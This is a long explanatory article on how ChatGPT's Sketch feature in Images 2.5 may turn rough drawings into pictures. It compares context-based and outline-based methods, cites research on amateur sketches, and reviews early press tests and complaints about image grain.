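pix2pix, ControlNet and T2I-Adapter treat a drawing as a map of outlines, and SDEdit treats it as an early draft of the picture. A more recent approach gives it no fixed role. The drawing becomes part of the model's context, the material available to the model while it produces its output, and the prompt explains what the drawing is for.

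First, an encoder divides the drawing into patches and turns each patch into a token, represented by a list of numbers. The words of the prompt become tokens too, so the model can process the drawing and the prompt as one sequence. A token for part of the cat's left ear might come a few hundred places after the token for the word "cat".

The model connects these tokens through a calculation called attention. For each piece of the new picture, it works out how relevant every token in the sequence is:

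weight of token j = exp(q · kⱼ / √m) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ / √m)

The list of numbers q represents the information relevant to the current piece, and kⱼ represents the kind of information token j contains. Multiplying the two lists gives a high score if they match. Dividing by √m, where m is the length of the lists, keeps the scores in a manageable range, and the rest of the formula turns them into weights that add to 1. For a piece of the new picture near the cat's left ear, a lot of the weight might go to the same area of the drawing, some to the word "cat", and almost none to the empty right side of the page.

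If the model is autoregressive, it produces the picture as a series of tokens, x₁ to xₙ. With c for the prompt and d for the drawing, the probability of the whole picture is a product:

p(x₁, …, xₙ | c, d) = p(x₁ | c, d) × p(x₂ | x₁, c, d) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, c, d)

Each factor is the probability of the next token, given the prompt, the drawing and all the tokens produced so far. Suppose the model reaches the left ear and gives a 70% probability to tokens that begin an upright ear and 30% to tokens that begin a bent one. It picks a token at random according to these probabilities. If it begins a bent ear, the next tokens will very likely continue it, because they depend on the earlier ones. Another attempt with the same drawing could produce an upright ear.

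The prompt can change those odds. "Tidy up my clumsy drawing" makes an upright ear more likely, while "keep every line exactly as I drew it" favours the bent one. Unlike a noise slider, the prompt can change the odds for the ear without loosening the cat's position.

The formula doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the drawing. That depends on the examples the model learned from. If they often included loose sketches next to polished pictures, the model may improve proportions that the user wanted to keep, or move the cat to the middle because cats in photographs are usually there. With the context approach, then, crooked lines should often come out straight, and a correct but unusual line could be changed too.

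### Where things are and what they are

An autoregressive model is not the only kind that can use a drawing as context. Black Forest Labs, a German company, published a design of a different kind in *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025). Kontext is a flow model, a close relative of the diffusion model, and it makes all parts of a picture at the same time. During training, the company mixed each target picture x with noise ε, so that xₜ = (1 − t)x + tε, and taught the model v to minimise

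‖v(xₜ, t, d, c) − (ε − x)‖²

The difference ε − x is the direction from the finished picture to the noise. A model that can predict it can also go the other way, from noise to a picture. In Kontext, the drawing d appears in the formula beside the noisy picture and never has noise added to it, so the model can use the whole doodle at every step. SDEdit does add noise to the drawing, and the noise that lets the model add realistic fur also hides the outline.

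Black Forest Labs placed the tokens of the input image after those of the new picture in one sequence. To preserve the layout, it gave each token three coordinates, which identify its image, row and column. A token in row 20, column 9 of the new picture has the coordinates (0, 20, 9), and the one at the same place in the drawing has (1, 20, 9). The shared row and column indicate that the two tokens correspond, and the first coordinate indicates that they belong to different images. The company also tried stacking the two images on top of each other, which would tie them together more rigidly, but this worked less well in early experiments.

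The coordinates explain how context tokens can achieve good spatial fidelity, meaning the image keeps the positions, sizes and outlines in the drawing. But the model doesn't have to keep them. If the user asks for a side view of the cat, the model can use the drawing for the cat's shape and ignore the original positions.

Kontext encodes an input image mainly by its appearance. The encoder compresses the picture so that a decoder can rebuild it, which preserves the ear's bent shape but doesn't label it as an ear. Qwen-Image-Edit, an open editing model from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses two encodings (Wu, Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, *Qwen-Image Technical Report*). One captures appearance, like Kontext's. The other comes from Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that can interpret pictures, and captures what the image shows.

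Qwen2.5-VL reads the picture together with the user's instruction, and the image model receives the resulting meaning encoding in place of the usual plain text prompt. The model receives the appearance tokens alongside the unfinished picture. According to Wu and colleagues, the meaning encoding helps the model follow instructions, and the appearance encoding helps it preserve details and structure.

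The Qwen team's examples show why a model might need both. To show the back of an object, the model has to change nearly every pixel while keeping the object the same, but to remove a stray hair from a portrait, it has to leave nearly every pixel alone. Turning a doodle into a photograph is between the two. The black lines and white paper should disappear, but the cat should stay on the left with its head turned the same way.

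For the doodle, the meaning encoding might record a sitting cat, and the appearance encoding the exact curve of each stroke. If the model relies mostly on meaning, the result has good semantic fidelity, which means it shows what the drawing was meant to show. The picture will contain a cat with two ordinary ears, though perhaps in another pose. If the model relies mostly on appearance, the pose will be right, but the picture may keep the bent ear and a trace of the marker pen. The prompt and the training data determine the balance, which can vary across the picture.

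A context model can also learn to follow lines strictly. An updated version of Qwen-Image-Edit, released in September 2025, accepts edge maps and body-pose diagrams, the kinds of input ControlNet was built for, without a separate ControlNet. A picture that follows the doodle closely could therefore come from either design, which makes it harder to identify the method from the results alone.

### Why "reference" suggests context

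In the announcement, OpenAI describes a drawing made with Sketch as a "reference for your final image" and a "visual guide". These words suit a drawing in the model's context better than a map of outlines that the model has to fill in, because a reference can be followed selectively. An illustrator working from a photograph, for example, may copy the pose and ignore the lighting. But a company could just as well call a ControlNet scribble a reference in a product announcement.

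OpenAI's prompting guide for Images 2.5 is better evidence. It advises developers to number the input images and say what each one is for, such as the subject, the style, the clothing or the background. In one example, the model is given a piece of pixel art and asked to draw a man on a motorcycle in the same style. In another, it is given a drawing and asked to turn it into a photorealistic image. Both pictures go in as ordinary input images, and the model takes style from the first and layout from the second only because of the prompt. A scribble ControlNet would try to follow the outlines in both pictures.

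The suggested prompt for drawings also suggests that the drawing serves as context for the model. It includes instructions to "preserve the exact layout, proportions, and perspective" and not to add new elements. OpenAI says that the ban on additions helps to avoid "creative reinterpretations". If the drawing is context, it makes sense that developers have to ask for the layout to be kept. Pix2pix could not take such a request, and ControlNet would largely not need it, because the lines go through a channel designed to preserve the layout. The prompt that ChatGPT fills in for a sketch may serve the same purpose as the suggested one.

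OpenAI once gave developers a setting called input fidelity, which controlled how strongly a model preserved details from input images. It sounds like the slider in SDEdit, but OpenAI hasn't said how it worked. Developers can't change the setting for GPT-Image-2, because that model processes every input image at high fidelity. The prompting guide for Images 2.5 doesn't list the setting. "High fidelity" here most likely means that the model receives the drawing in full detail, but the model could still straighten the bent ear in the finished image.

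The known weaknesses are also what one would expect if the model produces the whole picture anew, using the old one as a reference. OpenAI warns that its image models may have trouble placing elements precisely when the layout matters, and that repeated edits can change details the user wanted to keep. If part of a picture must stay identical pixel for pixel, OpenAI advises developers to paste the approved edit into the original themselves. But a diffusion model guided by ControlNet also makes every pixel anew, so this evidence mainly counts against the idea that the user's lines remain in the finished file.

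OpenAI repeated the same advice for drawings with Images 2.6, so the way they enter the model has probably not changed. Developers still send a drawing that should become a picture as an ordinary image, but they can now send marks that point at something as a separate input. A developer can send a photograph of a kitchen with a transparent layer of the same size that has a red circle around a vase. In OpenAI's example, both versions of the model turned the vase blue and removed the circle.

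A user's request may also go through a language model before it reaches the image model. In the API, a model such as GPT-6 Astra can call the image generator and decide whether to make a new picture or edit one from the conversation. If ChatGPT handles Sketch in the same way, the language model could recognise the doodle as a cat and include the word "cat" in its request. The image model would then receive both the drawing and the word, and the word would make two normal ears more likely.

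None of this proves that Sketch treats the drawing as context. OpenAI could have trained Images 2.5 specially on scribbles, added a hidden channel for outlines, or combined several methods. A user could learn a little more by sending the same doodle twice, first asking the model to keep every line and then asking it to use only the colours and ignore the layout. If the cat has the same position and pose both times, a fixed channel for outlines becomes more plausible. If the layout changes in the second picture, the model is probably using the drawing as context, although a system that can turn off its outline channel on request would give the same result.

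## How closely the picture follows the drawing

Whatever method Images 2.5 uses, a badly drawn cat brings three goals into conflict. The picture should follow the user's lines (spatial fidelity), show what the user meant to draw (semantic fidelity), and look realistic enough to pass for a photograph or, if the user asked for an illustration, for the work of a competent illustrator. A skilled drawing causes little conflict because its lines are roughly where a real cat's edges would be. An unskilled drawing has lines where no real cat has an edge, so the model can't keep them all and still produce a believable animal.

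In its announcement, OpenAI describes Sketch as a way to get the picture "closer to what you have in mind". This claim is about matching the user's intention, which the model can only infer from the lines and the prompt.

### One drawing, three results

Suppose a user draws a cat facing left. Its head is as wide as its body, only three legs are visible, and the tail grows out of the middle of its back. The prompt is "a realistic photograph of a cat".

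If the model keeps the outline of a badly drawn cat, it fills that shape with convincing fur. Spatial fidelity is excellent, since every line of the drawing would match the result if the user laid one over the other, but the photograph looks like an amateur edit. If the user wanted an ordinary cat but couldn't draw one, semantic fidelity is also poor.

If the model keeps only "cat, facing left" from the drawing, the result is a realistic cat with four legs and a tail in the usual place, but the user could have typed those three words instead of drawing. The cat may be sitting when the user drew it standing, or fill the frame when the user drew it small to leave room for a title.

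The model could also treat the distortions as intended and design an animal to suit them, such as a cartoon kitten with an enormous head, three sturdy legs spaced so that it can stand, and a tail with a proper base on its back. This keeps the drawing's proportions but not its exact contours. The fur and light can still be convincing, but nobody will mistake the picture for a photograph of a real cat.

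Occasionally, one picture can satisfy everyone by keeping most of the drawing's lines and still showing a healthy cat. A side view often hides one leg behind another, so a cat with three visible legs may still have four. A camera very close to the cat's face makes the head look huge, and a tail that curls up behind the body can appear above the middle of the back. This only works if the drawing's errors all fit a single camera position, which is unlikely for most doodles.

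The right cat depends on what the picture is for, even when the drawing is the same. A parent turning a child's drawing into a birthday card probably wants the cartoon kitten, while a vet illustrating a leaflet wants the ordinary cat.

### Why amateur drawings came out deformed

A few years ago, a badly drawn cat usually came out as a deformed cat. In *It's All About Your Sketch*, a paper for the computer vision conference CVPR, Koley, Bhunia and colleagues (2024) called the promise "what you sketch is what you get" deceptive, because it held only for people who could draw. They blamed the way systems such as ControlNet and T2I-Adapter tie each part of the picture to the same part of the drawing, so that a misplaced contour in the drawing is also misplaced in the picture. Training on outlines that a program had extracted from photographs made the problem worse.

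Reducing the drawing's influence did not reliably fix the problem. The researchers ran T2I-Adapter on sketches of a cat, a dolphin, a rabbit and a teapot at several strengths. A high strength worked for the neater sketches but produced deformed images from the rougher ones, while a low strength made the result follow the text more and the drawing less. The best strength was different for each sketch, so the user had to find it by hand.

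One method for Stable Diffusion removes the direct link between positions in the sketch and positions in the finished image. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, converts the sketch into 257 lists of 1,024 numbers. A small added network, the sketch adapter, converts these into 77 lists of 768 numbers, the format in which Stable Diffusion normally receives a text prompt. The drawing therefore reaches the image model in the same form as a text prompt, but it can record shapes more precisely than the descriptions ChatGPT once wrote for DALL-E 3.

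The researchers trained the adapter with three objectives. The first was the usual one of removing noise from a photograph. The second used a retrieval model, which finds the photograph that matches a sketch, to check that the generated picture resembled the drawing. The third kept the result close to what Stable Diffusion would produce from a caption, because there were too few pairs of sketches and photographs to learn everything from scratch.

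They also adjusted the training to the roughness of each sketch. Diffusion training picks a noise level t between 0 and T, and the researchers picked it with the probability

S(t) = (1/T) × (1 − ω cos(πt/T))

The value of ω ranges from 0.2 for a neat sketch to 0.8 for a very rough one. At 0.2, the noisiest level is one and a half times as likely as the cleanest, and at 0.8 it is nine times as likely. A picture's overall arrangement forms at high noise levels and its details at low ones, so the model mainly learns arrangement from a rough sketch.

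In the evaluation, 25 people who were not artists each drew 40 sketches and rated the results from 1 to 5 for realism and fidelity together. The new method averaged 4.52, ControlNet 3.68 and T2I-Adapter 3.11. On an automatic measure of fidelity to the sketch, they scored 0.81, 0.62 and 0.56 respectively. The paper reports a 23.45% improvement over ControlNet on this measure, calculated as a percentage of the new method's score. As a percentage of ControlNet's score, the improvement is about 31%.

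The ratings are better evidence than the automatic scores, because the automatic measure uses the same retrieval model that helped train the adapter. When the researchers left that model out of training, the score fell to 0.45, well below ControlNet's. But the ratings combine realism and fidelity in a single number, so they can't show how people weigh one against the other.

The method takes no prompt, and it sometimes confused apples with pears and zebras with horses. A Sketch user can prevent such mistakes by naming the fruit or animal in the prompt.

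### What newer tests found

In *SketchingReality*, Bourouis, Bessmeltsev and Gryaditskaya (2026) asked people about realism and fidelity separately. They used sketches that people had drawn from memory, in a limited time, after looking at a photograph. One sketch shows grass as a single strip of vertical strokes and a forest as a handful of trees. No photograph, including the original, could match such a sketch line by line.

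The researchers therefore trained their system to put the right things in roughly the right places. One network estimates which part of the sketch is the bear and which is the grass, and the training strengthens the influence of the word "bear" on the bear's part of the picture. The sketch affects only the noisiest tenth of the steps, so it shapes the arrangement more than the fine detail.

In the study, 23 people each compared 20 pairs of pictures, each with one from the new system and one from an older method. Against ControlNet on a larger version of Stable Diffusion, the new system lost on photorealism (40.4% to 45.2%) but won on similarity to the sketch (54.0% to 37.0%). Participants were willing to give up a little realism for a picture that looked more like the drawing. When asked which picture was the better compromise, they chose the new system 54.4% of the time and ControlNet 32.2%,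 and were undecided the rest of the time.

Bourouis and colleagues also tested FLUX.1 Kontext, the editing model that treats a drawing as context. Although it had no special training for sketches, it scored 1.226 for similarity to the sketch, above a scribble ControlNet (1.136) and below the new system (1.291). The measure probably favours the new system, which uses a closely related sketch encoder, but that doesn't affect the comparison between Kontext and ControlNet. If Sketch also treats drawings as context, Kontext's score is mildly encouraging for people who can't draw. Kontext still made mistakes, such as failing to place a dog properly in the grass.

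*How Well Do Models Follow Visual Instructions?* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests commercial models, including one from OpenAI. Its benchmark, VIBE, contains 1,034 examples of pictures with instructions such as arrows, boxes and sketches. In 100 of them, someone has drawn a rough object or garment directly on the picture, and the model has to turn the drawing into a finished part of the scene.

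A language model, GPT-5.1, judged every result three times. For the simplest tasks, such as adding an object inside a box, the score was

score = (instruction followed × rest of picture preserved × visual quality)^(1/3)

Each factor runs from 0 to 1. Because the formula multiplies them, a beautiful picture that ignores the instruction scores zero. The scores for the other tasks follow similar principles. Four human experts also rated 200 of the results, and their scores correlated closely with the judge's (0.96).

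| Model | Finishing a sketch | Copying a pose | Turning an object to a marked direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 88.0 | 72.3 | 36.0 |
| Nano Banana (Google) | 85.6 | 67.7 | 33.5 |
| Seedream 4.5 (ByteDance) | 82.3 | 66.8 | 20.1 |
| GPT-image-1 (OpenAI) | 77.3 | 64.4 | 11.1 |
| FLUX2-dev (Black Forest Labs) | 60.7 | 28.8 | 22.8 |

All five models did far better at finishing a sketch than at rotating an object. A sketch of a dress shows roughly what should appear in the picture, whereas a direction marker only implies it. The score also includes how well the new part fits the scene, so a score of 88 doesn't mean that the model kept 88% of the lines.

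The September 2025 version of Qwen-Image-Edit, which accepts edge maps without a separate ControlNet, scored 21.4 at finishing sketches, while its predecessor scored 54.7. Support for clean outlines evidently didn't guarantee good results with freehand drawings.

The VIBE results are only a rough guide to what to expect from Sketch. They come from GPT-image-1, which is three versions older than Images 2.5, and the sketches in the test already had a scene around them. A drawing made in Sketch starts on an empty canvas, so the model has less information to work from but no existing scene to preserve. OpenAI has published no figures for how closely Images 2.5 follows a drawing.

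Basu, Utintu and Song (2026), in *ProgressNet*, found that ControlNet on the image model FLUX gave worse results when the drawing was more complete. They measured quality with FID, which compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones and is lower when the two are more alike. The FID was 44.7 with half the strokes in place and 67.9 with all of them. Each extra stroke gives the model another line to follow, even if the stroke is in the wrong place.

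The researchers' own system, ProgressNet, feeds the previous picture back into the model as the drawing grows. Its FID barely changed, from 36.0 with half the strokes to 37.3 with all of them. Sketch may not have ControlNet's problem, since it probably uses drawings differently. Still, someone who can draw a good outline but not good fur could reasonably leave out the fur.

### Strength settings and words

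Bourouis and colleagues tried six values of ControlNet's strength setting, the multiplier for the drawing's influence, on 475 amateur sketches:

| Strength | FID (lower is better) | Similarity to the sketch (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 141.5 | 0.911 |
| 0.4 | 138.6 | 0.927 |
| 0.6 | 135.6 | 1.136 |
| 0.8 | 137.4 | 0.765 |
| 1.0 | 143.4 | 0.668 |
| 1.2 | 147.5 | 0.468 |

Both measures were best at 0.6. A stronger setting lowered the similarity score because the score mainly compares what the sketch and the picture show, not whether their lines coincide. At full strength, the picture may keep the badly drawn cat's outline almost perfectly but look less like a cat.

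OpenAI doesn't mention a strength setting in Sketch, so the balance between following the drawing and looking realistic depends on the prompt. For example, a user could write, "Keep the cat's size and position, but give it normal anatomy."

The wording of a prompt can make a large difference to Images 2.5's results, at least without a drawing. The model had a strict score of 14.9 on *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark of difficult text prompts. The score rose to 33.0 when the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first. Rewriting them with another model, PromptEnhancer-32B, brought almost no improvement, so making a prompt longer isn't enough. Some of the benchmark's tasks are counterfactual, describing things that contradict normal experience, such as a three-legged cat. Google's Nano Banana Pro was the best model at these and scored 23.9 overall without rewriting.

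The user can also change the drawing, such as by erasing the misplaced tail, and send it again. Basu and colleagues list Sketch among the tools that treat each drawing as finished and make the picture in a single pass. If they are right, the second attempt may have the tail in the correct place but show a different cat. Editing the finished picture is a better way to keep the first cat.

### The Tom's Guide doodle prompt

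*I tested ChatGPT’s Images 2.5* (Tom's Guide, 2026), published the day Images 2.5 came out, gives a prompt for turning a bad drawing into a detailed fantasy scene with dramatic lighting and believable textures. The prompt includes the instruction to "keep the basic shapes, positioning, and idea" of the drawing and ends with "Do not “fix” the underlying concept — make my terrible drawing look intentionally awesome."

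The prompt covers all three sides of the trade-off: spatial fidelity (shapes and positioning), semantic fidelity (the idea), and realism (believable textures). These goals conflict less because the requested image is a fantasy, where an animal with a huge head and three legs can fit in. In a wildlife photograph, it would be much harder to keep the shapes and still get a believable result.

The ban on fixing the concept is the weak point. If the concept is "a cat", the model could add a missing fourth leg and move the tail without breaking the ban. The word "basic" leaves similar room, because a large circle for the head is a basic shape whether it ends up as wide as the body or half as wide. Only "intentionally" suggests that the mistakes should stay, and it leaves open which ones.

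A more reliable prompt would name the features to keep: "The enormous head, the three legs and the tail in the middle of the back are deliberate, so keep them." Without this instruction, the model could treat the fourth leg as hidden. The user can still let the model clean up the wobbly lines, since hardly anyone wants those.

The request for a "highly detailed" scene could also cause trouble, because the user drew one cat on an empty page and the model has to fill the rest, perhaps with a castle, a moon and more cats. That may be welcome for a doodle, but a user who wants the space left empty can ask for that.

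Nobody has shown how well the prompt works. The writer, Elton Jones, asked ChatGPT for ideas and published seven of them. Jones reported results for only two, a 1980s portrait and a film poster, both made from photographs. ChatGPT wrote the prompt, but that isn't evidence that the prompt suits the image model.

### Plans, garments, labels and overlapping objects

The model can reinterpret a doodle of a cat quite freely, but it has to follow a floor plan closely if the proportions matter. If someone draws a 4-metre wall as an 8-centimetre line on a phone, each millimetre on the screen represents 5 centimetres in the room. A 3-millimetre slip of the finger moves the wall by 15 centimetres, which can make the difference between a wardrobe fitting and not fitting.

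The image model may then add its own errors. *GenPuzzle* (2026) tested GPT Image 2, Seedream 5.0 Pro and Nano Banana 2.0 on visual puzzles. Seedream scored 96.15 on Sudoku but only 2.07 on spatial generation, and no model scored above 10.67 on matchstick puzzles. The models produced invalid equations, changed the number of matches and failed to make precise local edits. The tests didn't include floor plans or the newer Images 2.5, but the puzzles required the same kind of exactness as a floor plan.

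A realistic picture can hide the problem the user wanted to see. If a bed takes up nearly the whole width of a small bedroom, an accurate drawing looks cramped. A model that has learned from pictures of pleasant bedrooms may widen the room or shrink the bed, making the furniture appear to fit. Writing the measurements in the prompt may help, but the finished picture still isn't reliable enough to measure from. Sketch is safer for judging whether a green sofa suits the room than for checking whether it fits through the door.

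A garment outline can be less exact. In one example from VIBE, Zhang and colleagues drew a dress in red over a photograph of a woman and asked Nano Banana Pro to change her clothes to match. Without the drawing, their prompt had to describe the thin straps, fitted bodice and puffy skirt at length. The woman's body also showed how large the dress should be. If a user draws only a dress on Sketch's canvas, the model has no body to use as a reference for the fit.

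Even a clear outline can be ambiguous. A line across the waist could be a seam, a belt or the bottom of a jacket, and one sleeve may be longer than the other by design or by accident. The model is likely to make the sleeves the same length because most clothes are symmetrical, so a designer who wants them uneven should specify that.

The model can also misread handwritten labels. If the user writes "oak" inside the circle for a table, the model could make the table out of oak or print the word on it. Both readings are reasonable, since people also draw signs and posters with words that should appear in the result. *VibeEdit* (2026) shows that a model can learn to treat marks and short notes on a picture as instructions, even without a separate prompt, but its developers trained it for this with 1.55 million pairs of pictures. OpenAI doesn't say how Sketch handles writing, so labels are safer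 in the prompt. If they have to be in the drawing, the user can explain in the prompt that they are notes and should not appear in the picture.

When objects overlap, the model has to work out which line belongs to which object and which object is in front. If the user draws a whole cat and then a chair over it, the two outlines cross, and the finished image could show the cat behind the chair, on it or, in a bad result, partly merged with it.

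Some indirect evidence suggests that several marks are harder to handle than one. GPT-image-1 scored 58.6 in VIBE with one marked edit, 47.3 with two and 42.9 with three, even though the edits didn't overlap. *Rethinking Scribble-Guided Image Editing* (2026) describes two typical failures in such cases: applying an instruction to the wrong region and leaving it out. Adding scribbles without instructions to the training pictures didn't help. The model needed examples with several scribbles, a matching instruction for each and a correct result. Both tests use marks on existing pictures, so a drawing of several whole objects may be easier or harder to handle.

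The researchers gave each scribble in a training example a different colour to avoid confusion between them. A Sketch user can likewise draw a cat in orange and a chair in blue, then explain in the prompt that the orange shape is a cat sitting behind the blue chair. Erasing the parts of the cat that the chair should hide also helps.

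## What reviewers found when they tried it

Few journalists seem to have published pictures they made with Sketch. Those who did got a finished picture from a rough drawing, but they drew simple things and showed only a few results. Other reviewers tested Images 2.5 with photographs and written prompts. Some found a visible grain, which probably also affects pictures made from drawings.

### Tests that began with a drawing

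Graham Barlow gave the fullest first-hand account in his TechRadar review, published on 8 September, the day of the release. He sketched a sign, and the review shows both his drawing and the picture ChatGPT made from it.

Barlow recommends Sketch for ideas that are quicker to draw than to describe. His sign is a fair example of this modest claim, because a few strokes can show its shape and how much of the picture it should fill. He doesn't say how good the finished sign is or how closely it follows his drawing. He also doesn't say whether he drew with a finger or a mouse, what he added to the ready-made prompt, or how many attempts he made.

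He found the release as a whole "welcome, if not groundbreaking", but he was more enthusiastic about the editing tools, calling them "a real game-changer" for the way he uses ChatGPT Images. Before he had them, he would ask for several corrections, then usually give up and start again. They could also help someone who starts from a drawing, since the first picture no longer has to be nearly right.

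On the same day, The Verge published its test with the mouse-drawn cat. Sketch turned the drawing into a realistic photograph, and gen-ai.news reported that the model interpreted it successfully. Drawing with a mouse is clumsy, so this is reasonable evidence that Sketch can handle shaky lines.

A convincing cat is weaker evidence that the model follows a drawing's layout. Image models have learned from so many cat photographs that the word "cat" in a prompt is enough to get a realistic one. Even the ChatGPT of 2023, which described uploaded drawings to DALL-E 3 in words, could have passed a test that only required a convincing cat. A drawing of a small cat in the bottom left corner, facing the edge of the page with its tail straight up, would have been a better test, because a model working from a brief description would probably get at least one of those details wrong.

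AInauten, a news site that reproduced the opening of The Verge's article, recommended Sketch for quick mood boards and social media pictures. It warned that images would still need editing to match exact brand specifications and make text legible, but gave no example of either problem. The warning about text would be easy to check by asking for a sign like Barlow's with particular words and counting the wrong letters.

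The Polish technology site Spider's Web published three more Sketch pictures on 9 September, in Malwina Kuśmierek's *ChatGPT dostał świetną nową funkcję. Twoje bazgroły zamieni w coś sensownego* (2026). Kuśmierek calls Sketch a great new feature and tells readers that it doesn't matter whether they can draw. Judging by their file names, the pictures show a rose, some stars and a tit. The tit may be the most informative, because the bird has distinctive markings that a rough drawing may leave out, and the model would then have to get them from the prompt or its training. But Kuśmierek explains Sketch mainly through OpenAI's description and doesn't discuss how the individual pictures turned out.

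Elton Jones' list of prompts for Tom's Guide includes no picture made with Sketch. In the other Tom's Guide article, a how-to from 17 October, David Crookes presents drawing as an alternative to long prompts, which is close to Barlow's view of when the tool is useful.

### Tests that began with a photograph or a prompt

OpenAI gave Axios early access to Images 2.5. The reporter tried it on a cat photo, a friend's tattoo and a logo, but didn't start any of these tasks with a drawing.

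The logo is the most useful of the three examples for thinking about Sketch. The reporter asked for a logo for Axios' coverage of the 2028 Olympics that used the Axios logo but avoided both the word "Olympics" and the rings. The first version was "a bit underwhelming". The reporter then suggested putting the sun behind a downtown silhouette, and the result was better. ChatGPT applied it to a range of merchandise. A sun behind a skyline takes a few seconds to draw, so Sketch could have conveyed the idea just as easily, but its blank canvas wouldn't have helped the reporter come up with it.

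Axios also called the editing tools "compelling", including the option to sketch an object to add to a picture. This is the article's clearest praise for drawing, but it applies to editing an existing picture, not to starting from an empty canvas.

The photography site PhotoWorkout got impressive results editing existing pictures. Its article *We Ran OpenAI’s New Image Model on Real Photos* tested Sunburst, the slower version of the model, on a portrait, a landscape, a cityscape and a close-up of nature, with one prompt per edit and no manual cleanup. Asked to change the landscape from summer to winter, the model covered a red-rock mountain scene with snow and kept the ridge lines, a wooden fence and some cabins in place.

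Someone who sketches a living room similarly wants the layout to stay the same while the surfaces change completely. But the photograph in PhotoWorkout's test already had correct perspective, and the model could copy every ridge. A drawing of a room may have a sofa that is too large for its wall and a table seen from two angles at once. The test is therefore good evidence that Sunburst can preserve a layout, but not of how it handles one that needs correcting. It is also unclear whether people using Sketch get Sunburst.

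For its *GPT Image 2.5 Review*, MindStudio, a company that sells AI software, tested the model mostly with written prompts, including some that older image models often get wrong. Asked for a wine glass filled to the top, the model filled it generously, and asked for a clock showing 5:15, it drew the right time. These prompts are hard because most photographs of wine glasses show them partly full and clocks in advertisements usually show 10:10, so a model that follows its training examples too closely will draw those instead.

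The same tendency could spoil an unusual drawing, such as a child's house with its door on the roof. The glass and clock results suggest that Images 2.5 can avoid this, at least when the prompt describes the unusual feature in words. They don't show whether drawing the feature has the same effect as describing it.

The model had more trouble when MindStudio combined several requests. A pelican riding a bicycle came out well, with only small problems around the pedals. When the testers asked for a pelican riding a bicycle at 5:15 while holding a glass of wine, the picture contained an extra digital clock, the bird's legs were stretched like a flamingo's, and both pedals were on the same side. A drawing might have prevented these errors by showing where the legs and pedals go, but it could also have made the task harder by adding constraints.

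MindStudio got some of its best results when it used the image model with Astra, an OpenAI reasoning model. Given one reference picture, the system produced the same character from four camera angles. The first version cut off the feet, and the system corrected this without being asked. The choice of chat model may therefore also affect Sketch's output, even with the same drawing and prompt.

MindStudio's review has useful examples, but its comparisons call for some caution because MindStudio compares Images 2.5 with GPT Image 1, although OpenAI had released two other versions in between.

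### The noise complaint

Noise in a photograph is unwanted, fine variation in brightness or colour, like the grain in a picture taken in poor light. It is easiest to see in areas that should be smooth, such as a clear sky or a painted wall.

Two days after the release, Eric Hal Schwartz covered complaints from Reddit users in TechRadar's *'The noise patterns are awful'*. He ran his own tests and agreed with the users, describing a "synthetic fuzz" over even the sharpest images. He still thought many of the new features were useful, naming Sketch first. His criticism contrasts with OpenAI's promise of richer textures in the announcement, though a picture can have detailed fur or fabric and still have grain in the background.

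The problem predates Images 2.5. Users of OpenAI's developer forum had been tracking it in a thread on the previous model, *Collection of GPT-image-generator 2.0 issues, bugs, and work-around tips (check first post)*. The thread describes two related faults. In the first, the generator reused data from earlier pictures in the same series, so noise built up and became severe after three to five pictures. If the noise grew by half each time, for example, it would be about 7.6 times as strong after five rounds (1.5⁵).

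According to the thread, OpenAI fixed this fault by no longer making each new picture depend on the previous ones. The second fault, visible noise in individual pictures, remained. The thread calls the noise disturbing and compares it to the artefacts in a badly compressed music file.

OpenAI knew about the complaints. A user in the same thread, dissatisfied with the progress, quoted several replies from OpenAI researcher Boyuan Chen, including "I am actively working on it" and "Will fix". These replies were about Images 2.0, so they aren't a response to Schwartz, but they do show that OpenAI regarded the noise as a fault rather than a matter of taste.

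MindStudio found that the new model had reduced the grain without removing it. This fits with Schwartz's article, since even less grain can still annoy people who look closely. MindStudio also noticed that some people in the foreground looked pasted into the scene. In one test, a man in a blue suit didn't quite seem to belong on the street where he was walking. This pasted-in look could be more of a problem than grain in a picture made from a drawing of several objects.

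None of these testers checked pictures made with Sketch for noise, but such pictures probably have it because they come from the same image model. Some may show it more clearly than average, since a sketch of one object on an empty canvas often produces a picture with a plain background, which has little detail to hide it.

How noticeable the grain is also depends on the style. OpenAI suggests turning a sketch of a house into a watercolour, where a little grain could go unnoticed because watercolours already have paper texture and uneven colour. It would be harder to ignore in a product photograph on a white background.

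The size at which people view the picture also affects how visible the grain is. MindStudio measured the usual output in ChatGPT at about 1,672 by 941 pixels. A phone screen shrinks the picture, which averages out some of the grain. At 300 dots per inch, a common standard for good prints, the picture would be only about 14 by 8 centimetres. Anyone who wants a poster has to enlarge it, which may make the grain more visible.

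It isn't clear whether the noise persisted in Images 2.6, which OpenAI released in November. OpenAI did not list noise among the main changes, but it may have reduced it without saying so. A user can check by opening a picture at full size and looking at the smoothest area.

### How much a few good pictures can show

Barlow's sign, The Verge's cat and the three pictures on Spider's Web make five examples. Even if all five were first attempts and everyone involved was happy with them, Sketch might still fail quite often, and these testers might have been lucky.

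Simple arithmetic shows how often. If Sketch fails with probability f, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5%, a common threshold for calling a result unlikely, gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the results:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Successes without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
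| 120 | 2.5% |

Five good pictures don't rule out a failure rate of almost half. The formula also requires that the testers picked typical drawings at random, which they almost certainly didn't. A journalist with a deadline is likely to draw something easy to recognise, such as a cat. Nobody tested a floor plan, a garment or a crowd of overlapping figures.

Journalists also choose which pictures to publish. If half of all attempts fail, someone who makes four has a 94% chance of getting at least one good picture. Publishing the best one is normal in a news article, where the picture illustrates what a tool can do. It is a problem only if readers expect the same quality on their first try.

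The testers may not have used the same system. *ChatGPT Images 2.5* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reported an uneven rollout, with different users getting different models at different times. Barlow and Axios tested before the public release, while Schwartz's article came out two days after it. Schwartz may have seen more noise than Barlow because he looked more closely or because he had a different version of the model. MindStudio suspected that ChatGPT used Flare by default.

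The reviewers were reporters. Illustrators and designers may judge the results differently, since a fashion designer, for example, would notice a misplaced seam that most reporters would miss. But OpenAI made Sketch for people who aren't artists, so a reporter drawing with a mouse is close to the intended user.

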